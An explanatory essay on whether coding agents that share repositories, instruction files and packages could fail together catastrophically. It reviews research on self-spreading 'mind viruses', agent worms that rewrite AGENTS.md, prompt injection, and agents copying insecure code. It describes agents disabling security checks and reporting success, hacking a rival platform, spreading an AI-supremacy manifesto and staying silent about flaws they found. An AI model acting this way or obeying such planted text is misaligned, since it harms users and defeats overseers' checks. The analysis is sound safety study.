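# Could coding agents that share code all fail at once, and could that be catastrophic?

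## How coding agents read and change shared code

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands and change code with little step-by-step direction. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A developer types a request such as "fix the failing tests", and the agent works on it, often over dozens of steps, before returning a result. Each running copy of an agent is called an agent instance, and thousands of instances may run the same model at the same time.

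Two instances can affect each other without exchanging messages. If both work on the same project, each reads files that the other has written. Codebase-mediated spread is when a behaviour passes from one instance to another through code, instruction files, settings or packages that both use. Whether it could make large numbers of agents fail together, badly enough to be a catastrophe, depends first on what an agent takes in when it starts work and what it leaves behind when it stops.

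Agents already write much of the new code at some large software companies, by those companies' own count. Anthropic stated in its October 2026 prospectus that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), Anthropic does not define "contribution" in the prospectus and warns that no third party has verified several of its internal metrics. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave that figure in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and said that engineers approve the code. GitHub, the largest host of code, reported that agents started over 40% of the changes that people and agents proposed on its site in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's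 Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*.

The three companies reported these numbers themselves, measured different things, and all sell coding tools. An outside estimate is lower. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied work records from 718 firms. Agents accounted for 10.8% of proposed changes in that sample as of March 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. Six months of growth probably explains some of the gap between that and GitHub's 40%, since GitHub's own March figure was 17%.

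### Repositories, versions and packages

A repository stores a project's files and the history of changes to them. Most projects keep that history with a program called git. A commit is one recorded set of changes, with an author, a date and a short description. A branch is a separate line of commits, where a developer or an agent can work without disturbing anyone else. Merging brings the commits of one branch into another, usually the main branch, from which the team builds the finished product. A pull request is a proposal to merge that shows the changes so that somebody can review them first. Reverting a commit adds a new commit that undoes it, which restores the files but nothing outside them.

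Continuous integration is the set of automatic checks that a server runs on every commit or pull request. According to Tom's Hardware, typical checks look for leftover "to-do" notes and inconsistent formatting, and test that the new code works and does not break existing code. These checks catch only the kinds of fault they were written to detect.

Most projects use packages, which are pieces of reusable code, installed from a public collection called a registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Packages often depend on other packages, so one install command can bring in hundreds. Each release of a package has a version number, such as 4.2.1, and a project can specify either an exact version or a range, such as any release that begins with 4. A lockfile records the exact versions chosen for a project, so that the next machine installs those versions instead of the newest releases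 in the range. In practice, a new release, good or bad, reaches a project with a lockfile only when a person or an agent updates the lockfile.

### One working session

Coding agents differ in their details, but Claude Code illustrates the general pattern and has unusually full public documentation. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides a session into three phases that blend into each other: gathering context, taking action and verifying the result.

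Each session begins with an empty context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. Before the developer types anything, Claude Code loads instruction files into that window. These are plain text files called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that hold build commands, naming conventions and rules such as "always do X". Anthropic explains that the program collects them from the folder where the session starts and from every folder above it, then joins them together. In a monorepo, one repository that holds many or all of an organisation's projects, a single file at the top can therefore reach the agents that work on every project below it. An AGENTS.md file can also reach different companies' agents, because several of them read it.

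The model then gets all this as running text. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent's first prompt as three texts joined end to end: the vendor's standing instructions, the rules and skills from the configuration, and the user's request. A skill is a reusable set of instructions for one type of task. Claude Code delivers the instruction file as a user message, so a line that a colleague's agent committed to that file last week arrives in the same form as the developer's own words.

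The agent then starts work. If asked to "fix the failing tests", it might run the tests, read the error output, search for the files involved, read and edit them, and run the tests again. It can run any command the developer could type into a terminal, including git and the package managers, so it can install missing packages. How often a person sees these steps depends on the permission mode. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before it edits a file or runs most commands. In auto mode, now Anthropic's default for interactive terminal sessions, a separate classifier model reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as unsafe. If the developer asks, the agent commits its changes and opens a pull request. Continuous integration then runs, a reviewer looks at the changes, and somebody merges them.

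Each new session starts without the conversation from the last one. Claude Code keeps some notes for itself through a feature called auto memory, but they stay on one machine. A colleague's agent on another machine sees what the first agent committed, but not these notes.

### What can carry a behaviour onward

Three kinds of content in a repository can change what a later agent does: text it reads as instructions, settings that run a command, and ordinary code it imitates or installs. They differ in how much their effect depends on the model's judgement.

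An instruction file affects a coding agent only if the model follows it. Anthropic describes these files as "context, not enforced configuration" and doesn't guarantee that Claude will follow them, particularly where a rule is vague. Claude may follow files of more than about 200 lines less consistently, and where two rules contradict each other, it may pick one arbitrarily. So a bad rule won't necessarily affect every agent that reads it. But a rule written for one company's agent can also end up guiding another's. Claude Code's setup command, /init, reads the instruction files of rival tools such as Cursor and Copilot and writes the relevant parts into a new CLAUDE.md.

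An agent also reads a lot of text that its user never intended as instructions, such as documentation, code comments, error messages and web pages. This text enters the same context window as the user's instructions. Prompt injection is text that someone puts in such material so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, an attacker might add a comment to a source file telling any AI assistant to send the project's passwords to an outside address. Claude Code has several defences, including approval prompts and a separate model that condenses most web pages before the main model receives them, but Anthropic acknowledges that no system is completely immune. An attacker who can edit the instruction file has an easier job, because the agent loads that file in order to follow it.

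Claude Code lets a project's settings define hooks, which are commands that the program runs at fixed moments. A SessionStart hook, for example, runs whenever a session begins or resumes. Hooks can format every edited file or block dangerous commands. For developers, the advantage Anthropic presents is that the action happens every time, whether or not the model would have chosen it. This also makes hooks an effective way to spread harmful commands, because the program would run a harmful command in a SessionStart hook without the model first evaluating it.

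In an interactive session, Claude Code holds back all hooks from settings files until the user accepts a dialog that marks the folder as trusted. Scripted sessions, which another program starts with nobody at the keyboard, skip the dialog. Anthropic warns that hooks committed to a repository then run with the user's full permissions, even in a folder the user has never trusted. Any plain text that a SessionStart hook prints also goes into the model's context, where the model may treat it as guidance.

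Ordinary code affects an agent in two ways. First, the agent imitates it. A model asked to add a feature tends to look at how the project does similar things and write more of the same, and it may copy a flaw or notice it. Second, the agent runs code, and here the model's judgement covers much less. The model chooses to run the tests or install a package, but whoever wrote the tests or the package's installation script determines what they do, unless the model inspected them beforehand or a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running commands) blocks the harmful part.

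Zhu and colleagues tested how the task given to a coding agent affects whether malicious code in a repository succeeds. They took copies of 20 real repositories, planted scripts that tried to send a secret to an outside server, and gave Codex everyday tasks there. The theft succeeded in a little under half of the runs when Codex was asked to run the tests, but in under a tenth when it was asked to fix a bug, apparently because an agent fixing a bug reads selectively and has less reason to execute the planted file. Codex also gave warnings less often when running tests than when setting up a project. Adding security rules to its instructions made it warn more often but did not clearly reduce the thefts, often because the warning came after the script had already run.

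The experiment tested what one agent did with scripts planted by hand, so it does not show that the agent would have passed them on. Real attackers have used packages and hijacked accounts to reach many projects at once, but a behaviour can also spread without an attacker.

### One wrong rule over two days

Suppose a team runs an online shop whose code connects to a billing server. Before sending anything, the code checks the server's certificate, a digital document that proves the server is not an impostor.

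On Monday a developer asks an agent to fix some tests, which are failing because the certificate of the practice server they use expired over the weekend. The agent turns off the certificate check in the test files, and the tests pass. The developer then asks it to add what it has learned to CLAUDE.md. The agent writes, "Turn off certificate checks when calling the billing server." This is fine as a note about the practice server that week, but it is wrong and dangerous as a general rule, because code that follows it would send customers' payment details to any server posing as the billing server.

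The pull request contains edits to four test files and one new line of guidance. Continuous integration runs the tests, which pass, but none of them checks the guidance. A reviewer skims the changes and merges them.

On Tuesday a colleague on another machine fetches the latest version of the repository and starts a new session. According to Anthropic, edits to an instruction file normally take effect at the next session, so this agent loads Monday's line. When the colleague asks for a refund feature, the agent follows the rule and writes it without the certificate check, this time in code that will handle real payments.

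If Tuesday's agent ran on a capable model, it might have questioned or ignored the rule, because turning off certificate checks is a well-known bad practice. But if Monday's agent had instead changed a shared function that all billing calls go through, the refund feature would have lost its protection as soon as it called that function, however careful Tuesday's agent was. If the first developer had said only "remember this", Claude Code would by default have saved the note to auto memory on the first machine, and Tuesday's agent would never have received it.

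On Wednesday somebody notices the rule and reverts Monday's commit, which removes the line from CLAUDE.md. The refund code is still there, and an agent that searches the project on Thursday for an example of how to call the billing server will find it.

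## The argument for correlated catastrophe, step by step

In a correlated catastrophe, many agent instances fail in the same way before people can notice the problem and stop it. The resulting harm is severe, reaches people far beyond the organisations running the agents, and continues even after the old files are restored. There is no agreed threshold for the number of agents or victims, so it helps to look at cases that fall short of a catastrophe.

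The online shop's refund code is a local failure. Even if criminals had used the missing certificate check to rob every customer, the damage would have stopped at one business. If thousands of agents at different companies made unrelated mistakes on the same day, such as deleting a useful test or misreading a date, the total damage could be high, but each team would deal with its own problem. A bad update that stops card payments across a continent for an afternoon comes closer to a correlated catastrophe, because many systems fail in the same way at once. But if engineers restore the service by evening with every record intact, the outage is large but not catastrophic, because people recover from it.

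Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, also classify the harms that a fleet of coding agents could do by how reversible they are. Both work at the US Federal Reserve but write in their own names. They count an outage as reversible, because engineers can roll back the change, data loss as partly irreversible, and a new security flaw as reversible only if somebody catches it in time. They list deleting a live database, overwriting a project's recorded history and changing credentials in a way that nobody can recover from as clearly irreversible.

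### Common cause and contagion

Many agents can fail together in two ways. In a common-cause failure, several systems fail because something they share has failed, not because they affect one another. In contagion, failure passes from one system to the next, and each system that fails can cause others to fail.

A widely used package can produce a common-cause failure without contagion. Suppose that 5,000 projects install a small package for formatting dates, and its maintainer accidentally publishes a release that deletes files from whatever folder it runs in. Agents in all 5,000 projects update to the new release on the same morning and lose files. Each project gets the fault directly from the package, and no agent passes anything to another. New cases stop once the registry withdraws the release.

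In contagion, by contrast, an agent would read a bad rule in one repository and copy it into a second, where another agent would read it and copy it into a third. Deleting the original file would then leave the copies in place.

Contagion keeps growing only if the reproduction number, the average number of new agents or repositories that one affected agent or repository affects, is above one. In the package example that number is zero, and 5,000 projects fail anyway. So an experiment in which agents almost never copied harmful instructions would be good evidence against contagion but would not show whether common-cause failure is likely. The two kinds of failure can also combine, for instance if a package steals passwords and uses them to publish infected versions of other packages.

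### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose 10,000 agents each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. On average, 10 fail per day. If the failures are independent, the daily number stays close to 10, with a standard deviation of about 3. The chance that 100 or more fail on the same day is less than one in 10^60.

Now suppose that a tenth of each agent's risk comes from one shared cause, such as a package they all install. The package fails on one day in 10,000, and every agent fails with it. The rest of the risk, nine in 10,000 per agent per day, stays independent. About nine agents fail on an ordinary day. The long-run average is still almost exactly 10, because 10,000 extra failures once every 10,000 days add one a day. But the standard deviation has risen from about 3 to about 100, and all the agents now fail on the same day once every 27 years on average.

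It would be hard to tell these two fleets apart from their daily counts. A fleet with a shared cause would have roughly a 90% chance of going three years without a bad day, so a clean record is weak evidence that no shared cause exists. The 27-year figure is also for a single fleet. If 100 separate fleets each had their own shared cause, one of them would collapse about every 100 days.

A larger fleet doesn't dilute the problem either. Nagaraj and Lee prove this for a model in which each agent's harm is the sum of a shared shock and its own bad luck. In their illustration, the shock adds 1 unit of harm per agent and strikes in 3% of cases, while bad luck adds 0.15 on average, so the overall average is 0.18. The shock is present in three-fifths of the worst 5% of cases, so the average in those cases is 0.6 plus 0.15, or 0.75. That average stays near 0.75 however many agents there are, whereas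 without the shock it would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew, because individual bad luck evens out. Their simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752.

Nagaraj and Lee chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from real deployments. The example with 10,000 agents is also extreme, since the shared cause makes every agent fail. In practice, lockfiles would delay a bad release in many projects. If it reached only one agent in 20, about 500 would fail that day, which is still 50 times the usual number. Those failures might only inconvenience developers, or they might do more harm, depending on what the agents were doing at the time.

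### The five premises

The argument that shared code could lead to a correlated catastrophe has five premises:

1. The content of a repository changes what later agents do.
2. The same harmful content reaches many agents, either because agents copy it from place to place or because they all use one shared point, such as a package.
3. The agents that receive it respond in the same way.
4. The failure takes effect before anyone stops it.
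5. The harm is severe and nobody can undo it.

All five have to be true of the same content, a demanding requirement that is easy to overlook when the evidence comes from separate places. In one experiment, a planted file might steer an agent, and one incident might involve a package that reached thousands of projects. If the file would never have spread that widely, and the package did nothing that its users couldn't repair, the two together don't establish the conclusion.

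How similar agents must be to fail together depends on the content they share. Two agents are more likely to react alike to an instruction file if they run the same model, but a package's installation script does the same thing whichever model installs it. Using a mix of models should therefore protect a company better against a bad instruction file than against a bad package.

The premises also aren't independent, because the conditions that let a failure spread quickly can weaken the defences against it. Nagaraj and Lee model this by subtracting the harm that controls can contain from the harm that agents could do. In their example, the potential harm on an ordinary day is 0.3 and the controls can contain 1.5. On a bad day, the potential harm rises to 2.2 and the same controls, working at 40% strength, can contain only 0.6. These numbers are invented too, but the mechanism is plausible.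 If thousands of agents open faulty pull requests in the same hour, reviewers will fall behind just when careful review matters most. It would therefore be a mistake to estimate the risk by multiplying the five probabilities as if they were independent.

### What the three replies deny

People who doubt the argument usually point to human review, limited access or version control. Each reply denies a different part of it.

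The main objection based on human review is that someone will stop the failure before it takes effect, because a person reads each change before it is merged. Review can also keep bad content out of the shared repository, so that fewer agents read it. Limiting agents' access reduces both the reach and the severity of a failure, because an agent that can write to only one project can't alter a hundred others, and an agent without credentials for the live database can't delete it. Version control can help undo the harm, since a team can revert a bad commit. These replies are all compatible with the claims that repository content influences agents and that agents respond alike.

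Nagaraj and Lee's model is weaker evidence against review and version control than it first seems. It assumes that review happens only after the irreversible act, so the irreversible harm in the worst cases stayed at about 0.30 when they varied the strength of review from zero to its maximum. When they did the same with prevention, meaning the agent loses the ability to take the destructive action, the harm fell to about 0.01. Elsewhere they count a mandatory human sign-off as prevention, because the agent can't complete the action without it.

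So how much review helps depends on when it happens. A person who checks a pull request can stop faulty code from reaching customers, but is too late to stop an installation script that ran on the developer's machine while the agent was preparing the pull request.

Several barriers should do better than one, but how much better depends on whether they fail for the same reasons. Dung and Mai (2025) make this point about techniques for keeping AI systems from causing harm, and it also applies to coding agents. If three barriers each fail one time in ten, independently of one another, all three fail together one time in 1,000. If they always fail for the same reason, they fail together one time in ten, and the second and third barriers add nothing. A company might use one model to write a change, review it and decide which commands to allow. A single blind spot in that model could then defeat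 more than one barrier.

### From Christiano's essay to monoculture

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an early version of the idea in *What failure looks like* (2019). He imagined a society that has handed much of its business, law enforcement and military work to AI systems. He feared that training would produce some systems that seek influence and behave well only while good behaviour gains them more of it. Eventually, he argued, society would reach a point where it could not recover from a "correlated automation failure".

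The failure he described begins with a local shock during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems fail in response. Their failures make the disturbance larger, which puts other systems in situations less and less like the ones they trained on, so those fail too. Frightened people make things worse. Afterwards, the influence-seeking systems remain and are too sophisticated for people to remove.

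In the argument about shared code, as in Christiano's, a small trigger leads many systems to fail together, past the point of recovery. The two arguments differ in how the failure spreads. Christiano's systems don't need to share a file, because each one fails in a world that earlier failures have already disturbed. Spread through shared code is more concrete and easier to check, since researchers can plant a file and see what agents do with it.

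The newer argument also leaves out the influence-seeking systems, which makes its last premise harder to defend. Christiano sees those systems as the main difference between his scenario and an ordinary accident. If a bad package causes a disaster and the agents involved aren't trying to keep power, people can switch them off and start rebuilding. The harm would have to last for some other reason, such as deaths or the loss of records that nobody can reconstruct.

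Christiano offered a scenario without experiments and conceded that any precise vision of catastrophe is unlikely to come true in detail. But the arithmetic above fits well with his warning that if people get good at fixing small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alert them to the larger danger.

Later accounts put more weight on how similar the systems are. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note that few organisations can afford to build the best models. If that continues, they argue, a few similar models will power a great many agents, which will share weaknesses and biases. Even rival companies' models could be alike because their training data overlaps. They acknowledge that new developers had recently produced strong models more cheaply, which might widen the choice. Their suggested remedies include using a variety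 of models and releasing updates gradually.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting failure "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. Its hypothetical example is a bank's fraud-detection system with five specialised agents, all adapted from one base model. Fraudsters find a pattern of wording that the base model misreads. All five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. The fraud continues until human auditors spot it.

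Reid and colleagues distinguish this from conformity bias, in which agents persuade each other of an error. The five fraud agents would have been wrong even if they had never communicated, so theirs was a common-cause failure. The report does not assess how severe such failures might be, because that depends on what an organisation uses its agents for. It therefore supports the premise that agents respond alike but does not address the premise about severe harm.

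Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, extend the concern to agents at competing firms. Agents with similar models and training data may settle on the same strategy without any agreement between their owners, and in financial markets this could cause sudden, destabilising price movements. Reed and colleagues say that correlated behaviour among people, by contrast, is always intentional, which seems too strong, since depositors in a bank run act alike without planning to. Their separate worry that many critical services depend on the same few cloud and model providers is more convincing.

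A shared weakness alone does not make agents fail on the same day. The five fraud agents fail together because they all examine the same transactions. Coding agents at different companies mostly work on different tasks, so a flaw in their common model would normally cause failures at different times. A shared package or instruction file can trigger that flaw in all of them at about the same time.

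### Three origins of harmful content

None of the five premises involves an attacker or a power-seeking AI. Monday's agent in the billing example was working only to pass tests. Hammond and colleagues note that some risks from groups of agents come from incompetence or vulnerability and have little to do with the agents' objectives. Harmful content can get into a repository through an attack, an honest mistake or an agent that pursues its task recklessly.

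An attacker plants the content on purpose. A catastrophe doesn't require an attacker, but an attacker makes one easier to cause. Nagaraj and Lee treat an accidental bad update or poisoned package as a shared shock that arrives at a random time, whereas an attacker can choose the time and target the most widely used package. Dividing agents into isolated groups confines an accident that starts in one group, but it helps less against an attacker, who can start in every group at once. Where many agents share a model, an attacker also gains more from one successful attack for the same effort.

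A harmful instruction can be an honest mistake, like the rule about certificate checks. Errors can also build up as models rework each other's text. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, already an old model at the time, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each round whether it could still answer factual questions about them. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The experiment used news rather than code, and repeated rewriting could also garble a harmful instruction before it spreads very far.

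A reckless agent goes past a limit to finish its job. Suppose a security check blocks an agent's change, and the agent disables the check, commits the result and reports success. Every later change to that project then goes through without the check. Unlike in the certificate rule example, the agent hasn't misunderstood anything, and it has no goal beyond the task. Reed and colleagues warn that agents may break free of constraints that get in the way of their goals, and cite a July 2026 report in The Times that an OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself. They use the case to illustrate loss of control, but don't discuss whether such behaviour could pass to other agents through code.

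The origin of the bad content affects which defences are likely to work. A scanner that looks for malicious code may catch an attacker's script, but it is unlikely to flag a well-meant rule that happens to be wrong. Keeping outsiders out of a repository doesn't stop a trusted agent with permission to change it from adding such a rule. The origin may make no difference to the agent that reads the content later, since Tuesday's agent would have loaded the same line from CLAUDE.md if an attacker had written it.

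## Whether agents pass repository content on to other agents

A bad instruction spreads between agents only if they pass it on as well as follow it. Researchers have tested whether agents pass instructions on since 2025, mostly with text designed to spread and mostly through messages and configuration files. Fewer tests involve code, and fewer still involve ordinary mistakes.

### When spread grows and when it dies out

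Suppose an affected agent passes a behaviour to each agent it meets with probability p. If it meets k others, it affects k × p of them on average. This average is the reproduction number, and it is above one only when k is larger than 1/p.

With p at 0.2, the threshold is five contacts. If each agent meets ten others, the first affects two of them on average, those two affect four, and the tenth round adds about 1,000. If each agent meets only four others, it affects 0.8 of them on average, and the average outbreak reaches about five agents, counting the first. Chance matters early on, so even with ten contacts each, about one outbreak in ten would end with the first agent.

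The number of contacts can matter more than how reliably each contact passes the behaviour on. Suppose the behaviour passes on 91% of the time, but each agent meets only one other. The chance that the chain lasts five hops is 0.91^5, or about 0.62, and the chance that it lasts 20 is about 0.15. If each agent meets two others instead, it passes the behaviour to an average of 1.82 agents (the reproduction number), and the behaviour spreads.

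Agents come into contact through a repository when one reads what another wrote. A bad line in one instruction file can reach many agents at once, but to keep spreading it has to get into other repositories. As an invented example, suppose 20 agents read the line, each also works in two repositories that none of the others use, and each has a 5% chance of carrying the line into each of those. Each affected repository then leads to two more on average, and the spread grows. If each agent works in only one other repository and the chance is 4%, the average is 0.8 and the spread dies out. Fixing a bad line quickly lowers this average because fewer agents read the line before it is removed.

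### Ideas that agents pass to each other

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of deliberate spread. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads agents adopting it to pass it on. The researchers wrote theirs using a form of artificial evolution. A language model produced variations of a text, the researchers measured how well each one spread, and the model then varied the ones that spread best.

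In the first experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project. They took tasks from a queue, shared a folder, and could send each other private messages. The researchers gave one agent an ideology and the urge to spread it, and restricted it to sending messages. The ideologies ranged from fairly harmless ones, such as a devotion to whales, to harmful ones, such as the belief that AI systems should dominate people. At the end, another model read each agent's private notes and counted the agent as infected only if the notes clearly advocated the ideology.

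The harmless ideas spread among agents running nearly every model. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 resisted it. Ideas also spread much less when the first agent could message only one other agent, which then had to pass the idea to the rest. Text that worked when the first agent messaged the others directly usually got no further than this intermediate agent.

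Some of the Gemini agents that adopted AI supremacy wrote scripts to insert its manifesto into the files in the shared folder. More dangerous acts were rare. In one of 20 runs, an agent sent a command to the cloud platform's internal server. The scripts were the closest thing in the experiment to spread through code, but the experiment did not separately measure whether an agent could adopt the idea from reading an altered file.

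The second experiment tested longer chains. Two agents met, exchanged messages for ten turns each, and then lost their conversation history but kept their files. These included an identity file that the program loads into the agent's standing instructions each time it starts. Each newly infected agent then met agents that had never seen the text.

Most of the ideologies from the coding project did badly here. The researchers had to evolve new versions, and even then the message often drifted. After being passed between agents several times, a text promoting American dominance became a remark that the agents depended on Linux and a common type of processor. It still spread about as well as before, but it had lost its political content. The versions that kept their meaning mostly did so because they included an instruction for each agent to copy them word for word.

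Papadopoulos and colleagues also evolved texts that made agents create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, delete a user's files, run an installation script from an unknown source, or change how Git worked on the agent's machine. All four spread through both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and success rates stayed fairly steady after a small drop at the second hop. A fifth text, meant to steal secrets, never spread on Haiku.

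The Git text is the most relevant to shared code. It made the agent silently label every file it committed as managed by an agent, so its effect would reach anyone who used the repository. But the text's instructions spread through messages and identity files. The label contained no instructions for an agent reading the source file to follow.

The text spread more often when agents stored it in their identity file. Of the infected agents, 88% did so, and 55% of their later attempts to infect another agent succeeded. The other 12% saved it in an ordinary workspace file, and 17% of their attempts succeeded, mainly because they didn't bring it up in the next session. By the 1/p rule, agents in the first group would need two contacts each to keep the spread going, and those in the second would need six. An instruction file such as CLAUDE.md is closer to the identity file because the agent loads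 it at every start, while a comment deep in the source code is closer to the ordinary file.

### What stopped the spread

Resistance varied by model, and capability did not fully explain the differences. Sonnet 4.6 deleted the planted text from its own identity file and warned the other agent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always refused. But GPT-5.4, which had rejected AI supremacy in the coding project, was about as easy to infect with the action texts as the smaller Haiku 4.5.

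A short warning limited spread more than the choice of model did. The researchers added one paragraph to the identity file that described self-spreading ideas and told the agent not to pass them on. None of the action texts spread among agents with this warning. The researchers then tried to evolve texts that would spread among Haiku 4.5 agents despite the warning, but none of the more than 150 candidates got past the first hop. Some agents with the warning persuaded infected ones to clean up their own files.

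Giving agents work to do also reduced the spread, because infected agents focused on their coding tasks and didn't mention the idea. That is reassuring about messages but less so about repositories, where the next agent can read a bad line even if the agent that committed it never mentions it.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for mind viruses in the wild, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Among posts collected up to March 2026, they found about 2,000 attempts to start one, but little sign that any had spread from agent to agent. In most cases a few automated accounts did nearly all the posting, and the other accounts stopped when they did. On a private imitation of the site, the team could not evolve a post that spread beyond the first agent it infected. They had some success only after changing the installation script to overwrite the agent's identity file, so that a program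 copied the message and the agent no longer had to do it faithfully itself.

### Worms that use files

A worm is a program or text that copies itself from one system to the next. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built one for OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running personal agents. The worm, which they first called ClawWorm, gets an agent to add instructions to its own AGENTS.md file. Those instructions make the agent carry out a task each time it starts and try to spread the worm to the agents it talks to. The worm reaches new agents through web pages, shared skills or direct messages, so it can spread without agents sharing source code.

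In 2,250 trials on an isolated network, the full cycle succeeded 63% of the time. The rate ranged from 40% with Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant of the five models, to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5, the most compliant. Shared skills worked best, at 82% across all models. Once the instructions were in AGENTS.md, no agent removed them on its own in 90 further trials, each with five restarts.

Zhang and colleagues estimate a reproduction number of 4.2 for MiniMax-M2.5 by multiplying its 84% success rate by an assumed five contacts per agent. With one contact per agent, no model's reproduction number would reach one. In chains of up to five hops, the success rate at each hop was 96% through skills but 74% through direct messages, because agents weakened the text when they reworded it. At those rates, about 82% of chains through skills and 22% of chains through direct messages would complete all five hops.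 The researchers expect slower spread in real use, where other messages compete for an agent's attention and people may notice odd requests.

Written warnings helped much less here than in the mind virus experiments. The strictest set, which told agents never to change their configuration at the request of outsiders, cut the success rate from 65% to 37%. The two results aren't directly comparable, since the models differed and this worm could try each target three times. But Zhang and colleagues report that agents often read the warning and the planted instructions in the same file and gave both equal authority, a problem that would also affect a shared repository.

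A sandbox that discarded changes to the agent's files stopped the worm completely, but none of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations that the researchers could analyse had one switched on. This defence would also be hard to apply fully to coding agents. A personal agent can do without permanent changes to its own instructions, but a coding agent's commits have to leave the sandbox for people to use them.

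*AgentHopper*, a 2025 demonstration by the security researcher behind Embrace The Red, spread through Git repositories. Hidden text in a repository exploited flaws in whichever agent read it (GitHub Copilot, Amp Code, Amazon Q or AWS Kiro) and made the agent download a program. That program inserted the same text into other repositories on the machine and pushed the changes to GitHub, where another developer's agent could read it.

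The demonstration showed that a single text could work on several companies' agents and travel in ordinary project files. After the first step an ordinary program did the copying, so the spread did not depend on agents choosing to pass anything on. The program asked for approval before it touched each repository, so this was never an outbreak, and the companies have since fixed the flaws. The researcher reports no success rate. Among other defences, Embrace The Red recommends branch protection, which can stop a program from pushing straight to the main branch.

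Two later projects examine whether agents will themselves copy malicious content through code. *CARI* (2026) sets up a chain in which each agent shares only one new file with the next, without messages or shared memory. The first agent receives a malicious instruction and has to write an equivalent one into a test file. A fresh agent then runs that file, and a hop counts only if this agent both carries out the instruction and plants it again. *EVOMAL* (2026) studies agents that save small programs they have written and reuse them in later tasks, so a poisoned program can influence the next one they write. It lists no earlier attack that combined planted code, an agent that writes to its own library, and self-propagation.

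*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports that worms built for configuration files may also cross between different agent programs. In March 2026, the open-source developer Christine Lemmer-Webber predicted in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* that the first major outbreak would begin in an open-source project that uses agents to review or write code, and that the worm would then use credentials on infected machines to reach other projects. Package worms already spread with stolen credentials, as Phoenix Security's *Mini Shai-Hulud* describes, but they don't need an agent to read or repeat anything.

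### Copying without an attacker

In all of these experiments, someone wanted the content to spread. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested a more ordinary possibility, that an agent that finds insecure code in a project will write more of it. The ETH Zurich team gave agents identical tasks in copies of a project that differed only in how secure the existing code was.

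In one set of 96 tasks, agents had to write a new web application in a folder that already held several others, which they didn't need for the job. Compared with an empty folder, insecure existing applications lowered the share of new ones that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, while secure ones raised it by 4.4 points.

The effect was much larger in real C and C++ projects. The researchers removed a piece of code at the site of a known memory flaw and asked the agent to fill the gap. Similar code elsewhere in the project either included the necessary safety check or left it out. Across 20 pairs of tasks and five models, the success rate was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was unsafe. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

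The 3.4-point difference is between insecure examples and no examples, whereas the 35.4-point difference is between insecure and secure examples. For the web applications, the difference between insecure and secure examples is 7.8 points. The C and C++ tasks were also unusually likely to lead to copying, because the team picked places with a close parallel elsewhere in the project. Only 253 of the 1,507 known flaws they started from had such a parallel and a fix confined to one function.

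Still, the agents seem to have copied specific flaws, not just become careless. Insecure neighbouring code had little consistent effect when its kinds of flaws couldn't occur in the new application. When the researchers asked three of the agents to explain their unsafe C and C++ code, the agents said in 76.5% of their answers that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour isn't proof, but these explanations fit what happened when the researchers changed the surrounding code.

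When asked to check their work for bugs, the agents found the flaw 69.9% of the time, but they rarely mentioned it unprompted. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 never did so in their final messages, and Claude Opus 5.5 did in 11.8% of the unsafe cases. Telling agents to be careful with existing code, or to follow good security practice, narrowed the gap to between 11 and 32 points. Telling them to follow the project's style, a common line in instruction files, widened it.

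These models are newer than the ones in the mind virus experiments. A capable model may recognise a message with instructions to recruit other agents, because such instructions are suspicious. A missing safety check may be harder to recognise, because it involves no instructions and looks like the project's normal practice.

Sun and colleagues warn of a cycle in which each copied flaw becomes a template for the next, but they measured only one step of it. If we treat the average gap of 35.4 points as the chance of passing a flaw on, an unsafe pattern would have to influence about three closely similar tasks before anyone fixed it to produce one new copy on average. That could happen in a busy project with repetitive code, but many pieces of code never serve as the model for three others. The copies would also stay in the same project unless someone reused the code elsewhere.

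One mistake is known to have spread much further. In January 2026 the security researcher Charlie Eriksen registered an npm package called react-codeshift, as he describes in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*. Nobody had published the package before, but 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions telling agents to install it. A language model had made up the name, apparently by merging the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. According to Aikido, the security company where Eriksen works, the name first appeared in a single commit of 47 skills written by a model. It then spread as the skill files were copied, forked and translated into Japanese.

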